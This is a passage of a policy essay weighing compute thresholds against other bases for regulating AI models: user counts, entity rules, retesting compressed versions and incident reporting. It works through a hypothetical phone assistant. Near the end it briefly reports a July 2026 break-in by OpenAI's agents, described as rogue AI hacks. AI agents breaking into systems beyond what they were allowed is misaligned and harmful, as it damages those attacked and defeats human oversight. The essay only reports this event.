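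This doesn't mean that small models have reached the frontier or that compute no longer matters. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would fall under California's threshold but still take about 300 times as much compute as the 3-billion-parameter student above. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The disclosure is a good reason to lower a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, perhaps to 10²⁵, but it gives no reason to go as low as 10²³.

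Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, might remain useful as a trigger for longer than training compute, because a model that reaches the same loss with a tenth of the compute would still reach the same limit. Kaplan was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss and cross each one only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, and a limit based on it would also miss a weak model with 100 million users.

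### The dispute over 10²⁵

An argument over a lower threshold had already begun in Washington before Kaplan's post. On 17 October 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, wrote on X about a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reproduces the start of his post.

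Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his objection that 10²⁵ is about a hundredth of the 10²⁷ FLOP associated with leading models, and that large companies can absorb the cost of safety rules more easily than small ones. Both outlets take the 10²⁵ figure from Sacks.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for stronger federal rules in general. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote in June that transparency laws, chip export controls, and data on AI's effects on jobs were not enough. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. He reasons that a model's danger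 depends heavily on how its developer builds, tests and safeguards it, and on whether the developer is willing or required to hold it back.

Kaplan's disclosure came four days after Sacks's second objection and weakens part of it. If most of the year's Claude models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, then 10²⁵ is within a factor of ten of the compute used for many frontier models, though it may well be a hundredth of that used for the largest. The disclosure is also a practical reason to prefer the lower figure, since a threshold of 10²⁶ would miss most of Anthropic's recent models.

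Sacks's point about cost deserves more weight, especially the word "eventually". Training a model with 10²⁵ FLOP would cost roughly $61 million at the cost per operation estimated earlier for Llama 3.1 8B. If complying with the law cost $2 million, it would add about 3%. But if computing prices halved every two years, the same training would cost about $15 million after four years, and compliance would add 13%. Audits and embedded evaluators could cost much more than $2 million.

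Even so, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would not cover most of Silicon Valley. The forecast is for 103 to 306 models above it by the end of 2028, and some companies will have made several of them. Lawmakers could also exempt developers with low revenue, as California does for its most demanding duties, or raise the threshold as the frontier advances.

The argument is partly about motives. In August, Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences. Kahn replied in Fortune (*David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, 2026) that licensing doesn't necessarily let established companies shape the rules in their favour, and that many industries thrive under safety regulation. Anthropic could still benefit from rules that burden its rivals, so the cost to smaller developers is worth checking whatever its intentions.

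Compute thresholds can also protect small developers. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked whether the state should assess a system's actual risks instead of relying on compute thresholds. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* answered that without a threshold, every new model might need expensive tests for dangerous capabilities, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could afford but many startups could not. The article also conceded that thresholds are badly suited to problems such as racial bias and sexual images made without consent.

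A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would effectively exempt small models, since almost none come near it. But large companies make small models too. The threshold exempts a 3-billion-parameter assistant from Apple or Google, either of which could easily afford to test it, but covers a startup that trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 25 trillion tokens.

### Putting one small assistant through the alternatives

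Imagine that a large phone maker trains an assistant with 3 billion parameters, using about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. It learns partly from a flagship model's answers. The company compresses it to 4 bits per parameter and puts it on 100 million phones, where it summarises messages and answers questions. It knows little about weapons, but some of its summaries are false and the compression has weakened its refusals. A threshold of 10²⁵ would ignore it. This is how other kinds of rule might treat it:

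| Basis of the rule | Covers the assistant? | What it could catch | Main cost | Way around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Yes, but it would pass | Dangerous skills | Testing many harmless models | Test without tools or with few attempts |
| The developer as a whole | Yes | Careless practices across the company | Paperwork for low-risk products | Move the work to a separate company |
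| Number of users | Yes | Errors repeated on a large scale | Counting users fairly | Split one model into several products |
| Type of use | Mostly no | Errors in listed uses, such as hiring | Standards for each field | Disclaim the risky use |
| Retesting each version | Yes | Weakened refusals and new errors | Repeated tests | Leave compression to someone else |
| Incident reports | Only if small harms count | Failures that somebody notices | Sorting reports | Collect few complaints |

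Capability tests needn't be as expensive as Transformer suggests, because developers can screen models cheaply first. Suppose developers release 1,000 models a year, a full assessment costs $500,000 and an automated screen costs $5,000. Fully assessing them all would cost $500 million. Screening them all and then fully assessing the top 30 would cost $20 million. Google's multiple-choice tests of Gemma models' weapons knowledge were a screen of this kind. The phone assistant would rightly pass, but its false summaries would go undetected unless the screen also measured reliability.

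Regulating developers avoids arguments about any one model's compute. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose applying frontier rules to companies with certain characteristics, such as very high spending on AI research. A rule about released models could miss the risks a company creates through weak security or internal use of an unreleased model. An earlier post in Ball's newsletter, *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, argued that a threshold gives developers a reason to use less compute to escape scrutiny. Reducing one model's compute wouldn't help a developer escape a rule that applies to the whole company.

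The phone maker would be large enough to fall under such a rule, but the rule would improve the assistant only if the company's duties covered all its widely used products. If they covered only its most capable model, the result would be much the same as under California's law. The rule would also miss a three-person firm whose popular app ran on a badly compressed open-weight model.

The number of users is a better guide than training compute to the harm from everyday errors. Heim and Koessler reject it as a first filter because nobody knows it before a model's release. That is true of a new chatbot, which might attract a thousand people or a hundred million, but a company that installs an assistant on its phones can forecast the number from its sales plans months before launch. EU law already lets the Commission consider user numbers, but only when deciding whether a model poses systemic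 risk.

A good rule would combine the users of all versions and products built on one model, so that a company couldn't divide 100 million users into ten groups of 10 million. Users of open-weight models are harder to count because the developers can't see who runs them. Regulators could instead count users at the companies that build those models into products. Even a perfect count would be a rough measure of risk, because 50,000 nurses asking about drug doses may face more danger than a million people shortening text messages.

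Rules on use deal with that difference directly, and they don't restrict a popular but harmless game. They work less well for general-purpose assistants, because a maker can often avoid medical rules by saying that its assistant isn't for medical advice. A regulator could look at how people actually use a product, but if the assistant runs on the phone, the maker may not know.

Retesting every version would address the damage that distillation and compression can do to a model's refusals. It could be cheap if developers compared each version with the one before it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in harmful answers from 2% to 5%, at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about

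(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.95) / 0.03² ≈ 585 prompts

for each of the two versions. Suppose the phone maker releases versions in five languages at three levels of compression, and updates each four times a year. That makes 60 versions and about 35,000 answers. At 500 tokens each, generating them would take about 10¹⁷ operations, less than a millionth of the compute used to train the assistant. Checking that an automated judge scores the answers correctly would cost more, because people have to read a sample. The company should also test ordinary tasks and harmless questions, so that it notices if a new version makes more mistakes or refuses too much.

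The hard part is deciding who has to test the models. Thousands of people make compressed copies of open-weight models, and a law couldn't sensibly require hobbyists to run a test programme. A user threshold would help. Whoever provides a version to, say, a million users would have to test it, even if another company had trained or compressed it.

Incident reports can reveal failures that no test anticipated. California, New York and Illinois include incident reporting in their frontier laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). But Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California's law didn't cover the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, an omission that State Senator Scott Wiener calls a mistake. A false summary on a phone is even further from the law's definition of a critical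 incident.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines choices such as which companies the law should cover and how the state should sort incident reports. California is also considering stronger rules. In November the governor's office announced its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

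For small models, a reporting rule could depend on how far an error spreads. A company might have to report any false or dangerous output that it learns has reached more than 10,000 people. A phone maker wouldn't see most errors on its customers' devices, and it could avoid reporting them by not looking. The rule would therefore also need to make companies give people an easy way to report errors and investigate repeated complaints.

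Incident reports come too late to prevent the first harm, so they are a weak defence against a biological attack. They work much better for an assistant's everyday errors, because the first false summary usually does little damage and a quick correction can stop the same mistake from reaching millions more people.
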